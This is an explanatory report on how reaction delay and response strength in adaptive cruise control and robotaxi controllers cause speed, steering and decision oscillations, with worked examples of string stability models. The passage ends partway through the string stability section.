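# Traffic oscillation from delayed or overreactive control in automated vehicles

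## How an automated vehicle's movements feed back through traffic

Traffic oscillation is the repeated movement of vehicles to either side of a steady state. A car's speed may rise and fall around the speed of the traffic, or its gap to the car ahead may grow and shrink. It may weave within its lane, or start to pull out at a junction, stop, and start again. Human drivers have always produced such patterns. On a dense motorway, light braking can grow, car by car, into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards through the traffic, even without a crash or roadworks. Automated vehicles, in which a computer controls the speed, the steering or both, can produce the same patterns in much the same way, by responding to changes on the road too late, too strongly, or both.

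The term "automated vehicle" covers everything from cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) to robotaxis. ACC is a driver-assistance system that controls speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead, while a robotaxi is a fully automated car that carries passengers without a human driver. Both now share the road with human drivers, which traffic engineers call mixed traffic, and those drivers respond to what the automated vehicles do.

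### The control cycle

The software of an automated vehicle works in a cycle. Perception software uses sensor measurements to identify surrounding objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. A planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking. As the vehicle moves, the scene changes and the cycle repeats. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls this division into perception, prediction, planning and control the modular design, and contrasts it with end-to-end designs, in which developers train all four functions together.

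*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes two nested feedback loops in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The outer loop returns the vehicle's position, heading and speed to the perception software, so each new plan starts from wherever the last one has brought the car. In the faster inner loop, the controller compares the vehicle's state with the planned trajectory and corrects the steering and acceleration, by default every 0.03 seconds. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in that time.

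Even a controller that updates in short steps can run through many of them before the car responds to an event on the road. Latency, the time between the event and the vehicle's first response, includes the time the sensor takes to register the event, the planner takes to produce a new plan, and the brakes take to build up pressure. The perception software may also need several readings to tell real braking from noise. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) makes deployment conditional on perception keeping pace with the planning cycle, because detections otherwise go stale before they reach the planner. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a controller that receives a path without timing information cannot distinguish an ordinary tracking error from a plan that is already out of date.

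Developers are working to shorten the computing part of this delay. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has designed its own chip to process raw sensor data, and Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the system can make decisions "within milliseconds". *AutoE2E* (2026) presents a compact network from the Autoware Foundation that computes a trajectory directly from sensor data up to 76 times a second on one consumer graphics processor. Both figures describe only computation, but oscillation depends on the longer interval between a car ahead braking and the automated vehicle slowing.

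### Adaptive cruise control and full automation

ACC runs a much simpler version of the cycle. A radar or camera measures the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. The controller compares the distance with the gap the driver has selected, usually a time gap (the distance divided by the car's own speed, in seconds), and commands acceleration or braking. ACC does not steer, choose a lane or decide who goes first at a junction.

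The industry usually describes automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, defined by the engineering body SAE International. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists ACC as a driver support feature and a "local driverless taxi" as an automated driving feature. The two categories differ in who is driving. When a support feature is on, the person in the seat is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. ACC alone is Level 1, ACC with lane centring is Level 2, and a robotaxi that works within a limited area is Level 4. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, a person's role does not depend on how well they perform it, so someone who stops watching the road with ACC on is still the driver.

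A robotaxi has no driver to fall back on, and its software does much more. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, while a vision-language model interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle by the road. Another stage uses output from both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate layer checks. The vision-language model is too slow for real-time control, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so the fast component handles the immediate driving.

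Because their tasks differ, ACC systems and robotaxis can oscillate in different ways. An ACC system controls only acceleration, so it can oscillate only in speed and in its gap to the vehicle ahead. A robotaxi can do that too, but its planner also chooses between distinct actions, such as yielding or going, or staying in the lane or leaving it, and can switch back and forth between them. Car-following equations describe oscillation in speed and gap reasonably well, but they are of little use for describing a planner that repeatedly switches between accepting and rejecting a gap at a junction.

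ACC and robotaxis also operate on different roads. ACC is mainly a system for steady driving behind other cars, and researchers can buy or rent cars that have it, put several in a line and record what happens. Robotaxis work mostly on city streets. Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas before withdrawing them from all freeways in November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The withdrawal followed a California order that Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, traces to cars driving into construction zones, a problem unrelated to oscillation. As a result, fewer robotaxis now drive in the long, fast lines of traffic where most ACC measurements apply. Applying findings about ACC on motorways to robotaxis requires further argument.

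### Why a late correction creates the opposite error

Feedback means that a system's output comes back to it as input. When a person adjusts a shower, for example, each turn of the tap changes the water's temperature, and the new temperature guides the next turn. But hot water takes some seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. The water still feels cold during that time, so the person keeps turning. The water then becomes too hot, and the person overcorrects toward cold in the same way.

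Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts this into a single line of mathematics:

dT/dt = −k · T(t − d)

Here T is the error (the difference between the water's temperature and the temperature the person wants), d is the delay in the pipe, and k is the strength of the response. The left side is the rate at which the temperature is changing now, but the right side uses the error from d seconds ago, and this mismatch causes everything that goes wrong.

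For example, suppose the water has been 8 degrees too cold for a while, the delay is five seconds, and the person's adjustments change the temperature by 0.2 degrees per second for each degree of error. Once the first correction comes through, the water warms by 1.6 degrees per second and reaches the right temperature after five seconds. But the corrections the person made while the water was still cold are in the pipe, so it keeps warming for another five seconds and ends up 4 degrees too hot. It then swings to about 2 degrees too cold, and each later swing is roughly half the size of the one before.

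If the person responds twice as strongly, the water reaches the right temperature in half the time but overshoots by 12 degrees, which is more than the original error. It then swings more widely each time until the tap can turn no further. Shortening the pipe to cut the delay to 2.5 seconds brings the first overshoot back to 4 degrees, even with the stronger response. According to Budd, the swings in this equation die out when the product of strength and delay is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow when it is above.

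Control engineers call the delay "latency" and the strength of the response to a given error "gain". One example of gain is the acceleration a controller commands for each metre of error in the gap. Damping is the shrinking of an oscillation over time or from one vehicle to the next. Only the oscillation in the first shower is damped.

Designers do not simply use a low gain to prevent oscillation, because it also makes control slow and inaccurate. *Process Control*, a University of Cambridge laboratory exercise in which engineering students control a real shower heater with a temperature sensor 2.5 metres downstream, demonstrates this tradeoff. At low gain, the heater responds slowly and settles some way below the temperature the students asked for. Raising the gain makes it quicker and more accurate, then makes it overshoot, and finally produces large swings that do not settle. In a car,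 a slow response may mean braking too late when braking is urgent.

Even with instant electronics, the gap to the car ahead would respond late to braking, because braking changes a car's speed, and the gap changes only as the difference in speed adds up over the following seconds. A controller that aims at a fixed distance and responds only to the gap will therefore overshoot. It brakes while the gap is too short and stops braking when the gap is right, but by then the car is slower than the one ahead, so the gap keeps widening. The controller then accelerates until the gap is right again, by which time the car is too fast. This swing would repeat indefinitely at the same size if there were no latency, and latency makes it grow. Practical controllers damp the swing by also responding to the difference in speed, but latency reduces that damping.

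### Two routes to other road users

An oscillation in one vehicle's control loop reaches other people by two routes. Because the routes work differently, a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

In a line of cars, each car mostly affects the ones behind it. When a car slows, the driver behind responds a moment later, then the next driver responds to that one, and the disturbance travels backwards while every car is moving forwards. The car that started it is unaffected and may be a kilometre down the road by the time someone far behind stops. Whether the disturbance shrinks or grows depends on how each car responds to the one ahead. If each follower brakes slightly harder than the car ahead, a small dip in speed becomes a large one, and the line lacks what engineers call string stability. Researchers can test for this by having a car follow a leader with a known speed pattern and comparing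 the two cars' speeds.

In a two-way reaction, two road users respond to each other, so a disturbance returns to the one that started it. Suppose a robotaxi and a human driver meet where a street narrows, and both slow to let the other through. Each sees the other slowing and starts forward, then sees the other moving and stops. The relevant delay is the robotaxi's latency plus the human driver's reaction time, so neither party controls all of it.

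A controller that behaves well by itself can still oscillate when it interacts with another controller. O'Reilly's *Redesigning Your World of Showers*, from a textbook on business simulation, describes a hotel in which rooms unknowingly share one supply of hot water, so a guest who takes more leaves less for the others. In the simulation that follows, O'Reilly's *Simulations of World of Showers B*, each guest makes adjustments that would suit a single shower, and together they make the temperature unstable. More practice with the tap does not help. The analogy to traffic is loose, since drivers can see each other and the hotel guests cannot, but the point about design still applies.

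Recordings of real traffic are of limited use for studying how an automated vehicle and the cars around it react to each other, because the recorded cars don't respond to the automated vehicle. Waymo gives this as its reason for preferring closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated traffic responds when the robotaxi brakes or swerves and so "creates a feedback loop". The accuracy of such a test is limited by its model of how people respond, which is one of the less certain parts of the subject.

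The routes can also combine. When a robotaxi edges forward and stops several times at a junction, it and the cross traffic are reacting to each other, and each stop sends a disturbance back along the queue behind the robotaxi.

### Single stops and stranded cars

Phantom braking, in which an automated system brakes hard when nothing on the road requires it, is usually a single event rather than an oscillation. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than four years investigating complaints about it in 2021 and 2022 Tesla cars with ACC running, and closed the case in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes a typical complaint in which a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the system. The cars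 did not come to a full stop, and the agency identified no collisions.

Faulty perception is the more likely cause, since many of the complaints mentioned sunny roads with shadows on them. Nothing in that account involves a late correction that leads to an opposite one, and retuning the gain would not fix a false detection. Phantom braking can still start an oscillation in the cars behind. NHTSA considered whether the following vehicle came close enough to collide, but did not address what happened to cars further back.

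A car that stops and stays stopped is a different problem from oscillation. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several Waymo robotaxis caused traffic jams in November 2026 when they could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm. These cars blocked the road as a broken-down lorry does. They would have been oscillating if they had repeatedly crept forward and stopped. A smoother controller would not help a stranded car, which needs a way out or somebody to move it.

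The remaining questions about the repeating kind of movement are when it starts, when it grows, and how people nearby affect it. When it starts depends largely on latency and gain within a single vehicle. It can grow from car to car down a line, or from one exchange to the next between two road users. People nearby may add to the oscillation by braking harder than they need to or by misreading a hesitant car, but they may also absorb it, as a patient driver with a long gap often does.

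## Reaction latency and response strength

An automated vehicle's latency is the sum of several delays, and computing is often one of the shorter ones. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) breaks down the latency of a model car that a neural network steers around a miniature town. The median time from the camera taking a picture to the motor receiving a command was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the neural network accounted for 2.5. Reading out the camera sensor and sending the picture over Wi-Fi took most of the rest.

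### Where the delay comes from

The first delay on a full-size car comes from its sensors, which take readings at intervals. The Level 4 vehicle in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) has a lidar that scans the road ten times a second and cameras that take 42 to 120 pictures a second. If the car ahead brakes just after a scan, the lidar cannot register the change for a tenth of a second.

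Tracking and filtering add more delay. One scan gives a car's position but not its speed, so the software may have to estimate speed from changes in position over several scans. Every measurement also contains some error, so the software smooths its estimates. If it averages over the past second, the result describes the car ahead roughly as it was half a second ago.

Designers may also delay braking on purpose so that a single false detection doesn't cause phantom braking. For example, if the software brakes only after three scans in a row show an obstacle, at ten scans a second the car responds 0.2 seconds later than it would after one scan.

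Information that reaches the planning stage just after a cycle has begun may have to wait for the next one. Moving data between programs can also take longer than the computing. He and Shi measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on their vehicle, which ran Autoware, and 369 of those milliseconds were spent passing messages between programs. When they had the programs share memory instead, the total fell to 290 milliseconds. At 40 miles per hour, that shortens an emergency stop by about four metres. Robotaxi companies write much of their own software, so these figures may not apply to their cars.

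Finally, the brakes and engine take time to carry out a command. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of latency on teleoperated driving maneuvers*, put this delay at around 0.6 seconds for an automated car with a combustion engine. That is longer than He and Shi's original chain takes to get from perception to decision.

Some of this latency is dead time, during which the car does not respond to an event because no command has yet reached the brakes or engine. The rest is gradual lag, in which the car starts to respond at once but the response takes time to reach full strength. Sensor intervals, message passing and waiting for confirmation produce dead time, while smoothing and the build-up of brake pressure mostly produce gradual lag. Dead time makes a car much harder to control than gradual lag does.

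### Response times of adaptive cruise control

Manufacturers keep the designs of their ACC systems secret, so researchers measure the response time of the car as a whole. *An empirical response time analysis for automated vehicles systems* (2021) calls this the observable response time, which is the time between a stimulus, such as the car ahead slowing, and the controller's reaction.

Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) at the European Union's Joint Research Centre organised tests of five ACC cars driving in a line on the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden. They found response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. At the shortest setting, the cars kept a time gap of just over one second, so a following car might not start braking until it had passed the point where the car ahead began to brake. The longest setting gave time gaps of up to 3.5 seconds.

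*openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers ran these tests and combines them with two earlier sets from Italian motorways. At AstaZero, the driver of the lead car lowered the speed setting of its ACC, let it slow down, and then restored the setting. The drivers of the first and last cars kept in touch by radio to make sure the line was steady before each new disturbance. The researchers estimated a following car's response time as the time shift that best matched its recorded acceleration to the recorded difference in speed between it and the car ahead. Their lowest estimates for 11 ACC systems ranged from 1.6 to 2.6 seconds. These figures apply to ordinary driving, since automatic emergency braking is a separate function with its own timing.

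The best-matching shift includes more than dead time. For example, a controller with no dead time might aim for a time gap of 1.2 seconds and command 0.1 m/s² of acceleration for each metre of gap error, plus 0.3 m/s² for each metre per second of speed difference. If the speed difference rises and falls every 20 seconds, the car's acceleration peaks about 1.4 seconds after the speed difference does, because a gap error takes time to build up. The matching method would therefore give this controller a response time of about 1.4 seconds.

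Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the delay more directly in *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments*. A human driver braked in front of an ACC car, and the researchers timed how long the ACC car took to begin slowing after the lead car did. In 93 such events, one electric model took 1.33 seconds on average at its shortest gap setting and 1.44 seconds at a medium one.

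Even this interval is not pure dead time, since it varied with how hard the lead car braked. The response came about a quarter of a second sooner for each additional 1 m/s² of braking, perhaps because harder braking produces a detectable change in speed more quickly. It came slightly later at higher speeds. Gap setting, speed and braking together explained only a fifth of the variation in response time.

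Other tests found both shorter and longer response times. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Joint Research Centre test that measured 0.8 to 1.2 seconds for a single ACC car. In *First Observations about Response Times and Connectivity in a Vehicles Platooning Experiment*, Lanaud, Ladino and Buisson (2021) found a mean of 2.78 seconds for Cadillacs running CARMA, a US government research system. They had only 24 events, with a standard deviation of 1.61 seconds, so their mean could easily be off by half a second.

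ACC does not appear to react faster than people in ordinary driving. Lanaud and colleagues put human reaction time at about 1.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, including the time to perceive, decide and act. *Car-Following Properties of a Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control System* (2022), a pilot field test, found that ACC and human drivers had comparable response times. Theorists had expected computers to react much faster than people. *Delayed Car-Following Dynamics for Human and Robotic Drivers* (Orosz, Moehlis and Bullo, 2011) assumed dead times of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for computer-controlled cars and 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for human drivers.

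Published figures for human drivers also mix dead time with gradual lag. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) gives a "response time" for drivers pulling away in stop-and-go traffic, obtained by fitting a curve to each car's speed as it rose. That number describes how gradually people accelerate once they are moving and excludes the wait before they move. No reaction time reflects a driver's ability to look past the nearest car. An attentive driver can watch several cars ahead and start slowing early, whereas ACC systems usually track only one, according to Makridis and colleagues.

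Cars that respond late also tend to respond strongly. If the car ahead starts braking at 1 m/s², a follower that responds after 0.4 seconds is by then travelling 0.4 m/s faster than the car ahead and has lost 8 centimetres of its gap. A follower that responds after two seconds is travelling 2 m/s faster and has lost two metres, so it has to brake harder. In the first motorway tests in the openACC database, ACC cars responded late to the lead car's changes of speed and then braked uncomfortably hard. The following cars never did this under human control. Li and colleagues also found that longer response times were associated with harder braking relative to the lead car.

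### Response times of full driving software

The newest figures for a complete driving system on a production car come from an amateur test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which controls both steering and speed. *实测对比：特斯拉FSD v14.3.4行人突发响应仅0.45秒* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a YouTuber used a pulley to drag a dummy pedestrian in front of three cars travelling at 23 miles per hour. The car with the newest computer and software reacted in 0.45 seconds. The two cars with the previous generation of computer reacted in 0.675 seconds with a "Lite" version of the new software and 1.065 seconds with an older version, so the software alone removed more than a third of the delay. Small differences between three cars in an amateur test mean little. The test also measured an emergency response, and the same cars may respond more slowly to a gentle change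 in traffic.

*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports an even shorter latency, 277 milliseconds, for a driverless student racing car, and gives typical human reaction times at the wheel as 600 to 700 milliseconds. This human figure is about half the one Lanaud and colleagues use, which shows how much such comparisons depend on what researchers count as a reaction.

Full driving software can be much slower to respond in ordinary traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware in simulation. It started moving 1.9 to 2.9 seconds after the car ahead did, with a median of 2.0 seconds over 120 runs. The median is almost four times the delay He and Shi measured between perception and decision on their own Autoware vehicle. Cautious planning and slow acceleration from rest may account for much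 of the difference.

Autoware also responded too strongly in 81% of cases where another car cut in. However, Liu and colleagues estimated its crash rate at about 1,000 times that of an average human driver, so its behaviour is a poor guide to that of a commercial robotaxi.

Other researchers have added latency to driving software in simulation to find out how much it can tolerate. In *SWIFT* (2026), a delay of 100 milliseconds lowered the driving score only modestly. At 500 milliseconds the score was about a third lower than at 100, and at one second fewer than 1% of routes succeeded. Performance fell more abruptly in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), where the models completed more than 90% of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay but fewer than 10% with 200.

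These tests used different software and different tasks, so they do not establish a single safe latency. The *SWIFT* test also changed delay and decision rate together, so a car with a one-second delay made only one decision per second. Crashes and unfinished routes are indirect measures of oscillation, since a car that reacts late can crash without oscillating.

### What makes a car "twitchy"

The strength of a vehicle's response matters as much as its delay. People often use "twitchy" to describe three faults that make a car's responses seem excessive but need different remedies: high gain, reacting to sensor noise, and switching back and forth between two decisions.

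A car with too high a gain responds to a real change, but too strongly. It might brake as hard for a gap one metre too short as another car would for a gap five metres too short. Its response stays proportional to the error, so twice the error produces twice the braking. Lowering the gain corrects this but makes control slower and less accurate.

A car that responds to sensor noise keeps making small movements even when nothing ahead has changed. Suppose a sensor measures distance ten times a second with a typical error of 10 centimetres. If the software calculates the speed difference from each pair of consecutive readings, the typical error in the result is 1.4 metres per second. With a gain of 0.3 m/s² of acceleration for each metre per second of speed difference, the noise alone will keep changing the commanded acceleration by about 0.4 m/s². A lower gain would reduce these movements.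 Smoothing the readings would too, but more smoothing makes the car respond later.

Flipping happens when a small change in an estimate reverses a decision. For example, a planner might pull out at a junction whenever it estimates the gap in the cross traffic at more than six seconds. If the estimate wavers between 5.9 and 6.1 seconds, the car will start, stop and start again. The size of these movements does not depend on the size of the error, which is only a tenth of a second. Lowering the speed controller's gain would make each false start gentler but no less frequent. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which requires stronger evidence to reverse a decision than to make it.

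### How gain and delay combine

The simplest delayed speed controller makes the car's acceleration proportional to the speed error one delay ago, and opposite in direction:

acceleration(t) = −K · x(t − τ)

Here x is the speed error (the car's speed minus the target speed), τ is the dead time in seconds, and K is the gain. A gain of 0.5 per second means the car brakes at 0.5 m/s² for each metre per second of excess speed. Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, so when the target speed is constant, the equation is Budd's shower equation with speed in place of temperature.

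As with the shower, swings grow once K · τ exceeds π/2. When K · τ is at or below 1/e, or about 0.37, the car returns to the target speed without overshooting.

The lower limit follows from the conditions for a smooth return. Suppose the error shrinks at rate r, as exp(−rt). Substituting this into the equation gives K = r · exp(−rτ). The right side is largest when r = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ). If the gain K is any higher, the error cannot return smoothly and crosses zero.

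At the upper limit, the error oscillates indefinitely with constant amplitude. This requires the delay to be exactly a quarter of the oscillation's period. The strongest braking, which the controller bases on the car's highest speed, then takes effect just as the speed falls through the target, and the speed drops as far below the target as it had been above. With a period of four delays, the two sides of the equation have the same amplitude only when K · τ = π/2.

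| Dead time | Highest gain without overshoot | Gain above which swings grow | Period at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.92 per second | 3.9 per second | 1.6 s |
| 1 s | 0.37 per second | 1.6 per second | 4 s |
| 2 s | 0.18 per second | 0.79 per second | 8 s |

With 0.4 seconds of dead time, these limits still allow a car to respond strongly. If it is going 5 metres per second too fast, the highest gain without overshoot makes it brake at 4.6 m/s², which is hard braking. With two seconds of dead time, it can brake at only 0.9 m/s² for the same error without overshooting. At this longer dead time, the swings start to grow at a gain that commands 3.9 m/s², which ordinary brakes can deliver.

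Part of a measured two-second response time is gradual lag, so using the full two seconds as the delay in this equation would be a mistake. If a car has no dead time but its acceleration approaches the commanded value gradually, covering about 63% of the difference in a time T, it will overshoot once K · T exceeds 0.25. That threshold is lower than for dead time of the same length, but the swings will always die out, no matter how high the gain. With half a second of dead time and a lag of 1.5 seconds, the swings grow only above a gain of 2.1 per second. Treating the full two seconds as dead time would put that limit at 0.79 per second and wrongly predict growing oscillation at every gain between 0.79 and 2.1.

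### When stronger control makes traffic less stable

Real ACC controllers usually respond to the gap, the speed difference and the car's own speed, with a separate gain for each. Orosz, Moehlis and Bullo (2010), in *Robotic reactions*, analysed a general model of such controllers, illustrating it with 33 identical cars on a circular road, each receiving all its information with the same delay. Raising the gains on speed difference and on the car's own speed helps steady traffic stay steady when there is no delay, but can have the opposite effect when the delay is long enough.

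Suppose every second car is going 1 metre per second too fast, and the cars between them are going 1 metre per second too slowly. Each fast car is then 2 metres per second faster than the car ahead, so the speed difference it responds to is twice its own speed error. If G is the gain on speed difference and H is the gain on the car's own speed, each car acts like the simplest delayed controller with a gain of H + 2G. When the response to the gap is weak, the swings in speed grow once (H + 2G) · τ exceeds π/2, where τ is the reaction delay.

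For example, if H is 0.5 per second and the dead time is 0.4 seconds, the designer can raise G to about 1.7 per second before this pattern grows. With one second of dead time, the limit falls to about 0.54 per second. A designer who raises G to make the car follow more closely may therefore create an oscillation.

Orosz and colleagues call these short-wavelength oscillations because the pattern repeats about every two cars. An ordinary stop-and-go wave is much longer, with many cars slowing and then speeding up together. In the model, when the response to the gap becomes too strong, long waves appear first if the delay is short, and short waves appear first if it is longer. In one simulation, a car braked suddenly and set off a stop-and-go wave that travelled backwards, while short oscillations developed on their own among other cars.

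The 2011 paper by the same researchers suggests a difference between human and computer control by comparing the model above with one in which drivers receive information about the car ahead late but know their own speed immediately. In that second model, delay cannot start the short oscillations if the response to the gap is weak and G is less than half of H. An automated vehicle can also measure its own speed quickly, but its response still has to pass through the same computers and brakes, so some of the delay remains. Both papers assume identical cars with a fixed delay, so a real line of different cars would not follow their limits exactly.

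### Steering

A similar delay makes a car weave. Turning the steering wheel changes the car's heading, and the heading changes its position in the lane only as the car moves forward. If the controller responds late, the car is still heading across the lane when it reaches the middle, so it overshoots and has to steer back from the other side.

Speed makes this worse, because a faster car travels further before a correction takes effect. In the model that Ji and colleagues used, a car moving at 2.73 metres per second with a delay of 0.4 seconds takes exactly the same path as one moving at 5.46 metres per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The effect of the delay depends on how far the car travels during it, relative to the car's wheelbase (the distance between its front and rear axles).

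Ji and colleagues chose the gains that returned the car to its path fastest when it travelled 0.4 wheelbases during the delay. With the same gains, the car weaved before settling when it travelled one wheelbase during the delay, and the weaving grew at 1.4 wheelbases. Gains chosen this way remain stable until speed times delay reaches about 2.5 times the value they were chosen for. If the delay doubles unexpectedly, the planner can compensate by halving the speed. The model ignores sideways tyre slip, which matters more at high speed.

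Vörös and Takács (2022), in *Stability Analysis of a Hierarchical Lane-keeping Controller with Feedback Delay*, simulated a car travelling at 20 metres per second, including tyre forces. With a delay of half a second, raising the gain on lane position at first brought the car back into position faster. Raising it further made the car oscillate, and at still higher gains the car became unstable. The gain that settled the car fastest was well below the highest stable gain.

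Vörös and Takács also found that reducing a delay does not always help. In one simulated lane change of three metres, information about the car's position arrived 0.75 seconds late. The car reached its new path considerably faster when information about its heading was also 0.75 seconds late than when it was 0.25 seconds late. They had chosen the best gains for each case separately, and in the faster case the position gain was more than a third lower and the heading gain was half as large.

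## How a disturbance grows along a line of cars

A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. A line can lack string stability even when every car has single-vehicle stability, meaning that each car settles to a steady speed when the car ahead drives steadily. In such a line, each car's speed swings more widely than that of the car ahead before it settles.

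*Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following* (Li and Zhou, 2025) surveys the several ways engineers have defined string stability. An early definition requires only that every car's oscillation stays bounded and eventually dies out. A stricter one requires that no car's oscillation is larger than that of the car ahead, whatever its period. When the cars in a line behave differently, some researchers compare only the first and last cars. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) does this for a line in which some cars keep longer gaps than others. If one car enlarges an oscillation by 12% and the next reduces it by 15%, the pair passes this head-to-tail test but fails the stricter car-by-car one.

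The usual calculation follows one smooth oscillation at a time. This works because any pattern of speeding up and slowing down is a sum of such oscillations with different periods, and a linear controller, whose response is proportional to the error, handles each one separately.

### The 1958 model

Researchers at General Motors worked out the basic theory in the late 1950s. In the model that Chandler, Herman and Montroll published in 1958 in *Traffic Dynamics*, a driver tries to match the speed of the car ahead, but responds late:

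acceleration(t) = K · [leader's speed(t − τ) − own speed(t − τ)]

K is the gain and τ is the delay. When the leader's speed is constant, this is the same as the simplest delayed controller, so a single car's swings die out as long as K · τ is below π/2.

Now suppose the leader's speed rises and falls smoothly at an angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period. The follower's speed then rises and falls with the same period, and the size of its swing relative to the leader's is

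1 / √(1 + (ω/K)² − 2 · (ω/K) · sin(ωτ))

An oscillation grows along the line whenever ω/K is less than 2 · sin(ωτ). For slow oscillations, sin(ωτ) is nearly ωτ, so the condition becomes K · τ > 1/2. If K · τ is 1/2 or less, no oscillation grows at any period. A line of cars becomes unstable at less than a third of the gain that would make a single car unstable.

The delay makes the disturbance grow. When the leader begins to speed up again, the follower is still responding to the earlier slowdown, and if the gain is high enough, the follower's speed drops below the leader's lowest speed.

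With a gain of 0.7 per second and a delay of one second (K · τ = 0.7), a single car settles quickly behind a steady leader, and each swing is only about a fifth as large as the one before. A test of that one car would not reveal that, in a line of such cars, every oscillation with a period longer than about 4.6 seconds grows from one car to the next. The fastest-growing one has a period of about 6.6 seconds and grows by 26% per car, which makes it five times as large after seven cars.

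Chandler, Herman and Montroll also measured real drivers and found a delay of about 1.5 seconds and a gain of about 0.37 per second. The product of the two is 0.56, slightly above the limit, and they concluded that people drive "on the verge of instability". In their model the worst disturbance would grow by only about 3% per car, so a wave would become noticeable only in a long line of traffic.

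Herman, Montroll and colleagues (1959) derived stability criteria for both a single car and a line of cars in *Traffic dynamics; analysis of stability in car following*. Rothery, one of those colleagues, later described a simulation of the unstable case in *Car Following Models*. Nine cars drive 12 metres apart with K · τ at 0.8, and the lead car slows by 8 kilometres per hour over two seconds before returning to its original speed. The gap between the seventh and eighth cars falls to zero about 24 seconds after the lead car starts to brake. In another run, with K · τ at 0.5, a similar disturbance shrank as it travelled back along the line.

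In this model, a disturbance takes 1/K seconds to pass from one car to the next, regardless of the delay. With a gain (K) of 0.7, that is 1.4 seconds. Having each car also respond to the second car ahead doesn't help much. Rothery finds that, to a first approximation, the gain on the second car adds to the gain on the nearest car, and the total has to stay within the same limit.

The model's main weakness is that drivers never correct the gap. If a line slows by 7 metres per second with a gain of 0.7, every gap shrinks by 10 metres, whether or not that leaves a sensible following distance. Drivers also respond to a given speed difference in the same way at a gap of 5 metres as at several hundred.

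### The standard model of adaptive cruise control

An ACC controller does correct the gap. In the form that Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used to represent production cars, leaving out delay for now, the rule is

acceleration = k1 · (gap − standstill gap − T · own speed) + k2 · (leader's speed − own speed)

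T is the time gap in seconds, k1 is the gain on gap error and k2 is the gain on speed difference.

To find how a disturbance passes through such a car, let u be the leader's departure from the steady speed, w the follower's, and g the change in the gap. A dash means the rate of change.

g′ = u − w

w′ = k1 · (g − T · w) + k2 · (u − w)

Taking the rate of change of the second equation and using the first to eliminate g gives

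w″ + (k1 · T + k2) · w′ + k1 · w = k2 · u′ + k1 · u

For a smooth oscillation, taking a rate of change multiplies its size by ω and shifts it by a quarter of a period. The square of the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's is therefore

(k1² + k2² · ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1 · T + k2)² · ω²)

The follower's swing is no larger than the leader's when the top of this fraction is no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

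ω² + k1² · T² + 2 · k1 · k2 · T − 2 · k1 ≥ 0

The term ω² makes this easier to satisfy for fast oscillations, so very slow ones are the hardest case. With ω at zero, dividing by k1 gives the condition for string stability without delay:

k1 · T² + 2 · k2 · T ≥ 2

Orosz and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for their more general model, both for cars on a circular road and for a line behind a leader. If T is zero, so that the target distance is the same at every speed, the left side is zero and no gains satisfy the condition. A longer time gap always helps satisfy it, and so does a higher gain on either term as long as there is no delay.

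### A worked example

One of the cases that Gunter and colleagues analysed has k1 = 0.2 per second squared, k2 = 0.2 per second and T = 1.5 seconds. The left side of the condition is then 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, which is well short of 2. (They included a delay of 0.1 seconds and also found the line unstable.)

Even with no delay, a line of cars with these settings amplifies every oscillation with a period longer than 14.4 seconds. The fastest-growing oscillation has a period of about 21 seconds and grows by 12% per car, so it is 2.2 times as large after seven cars and ten times as large after 20. A single car with the same settings would seem well behaved, because behind a steady leader each of its swings is about an eighth the size of the one before.

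Raising k2 to 0.55 brings the left side to 0.45 + 1.65 = 2.10, which satisfies the condition. The table compares the two settings. A ratio above 1 means the swing grows from one car to the next.

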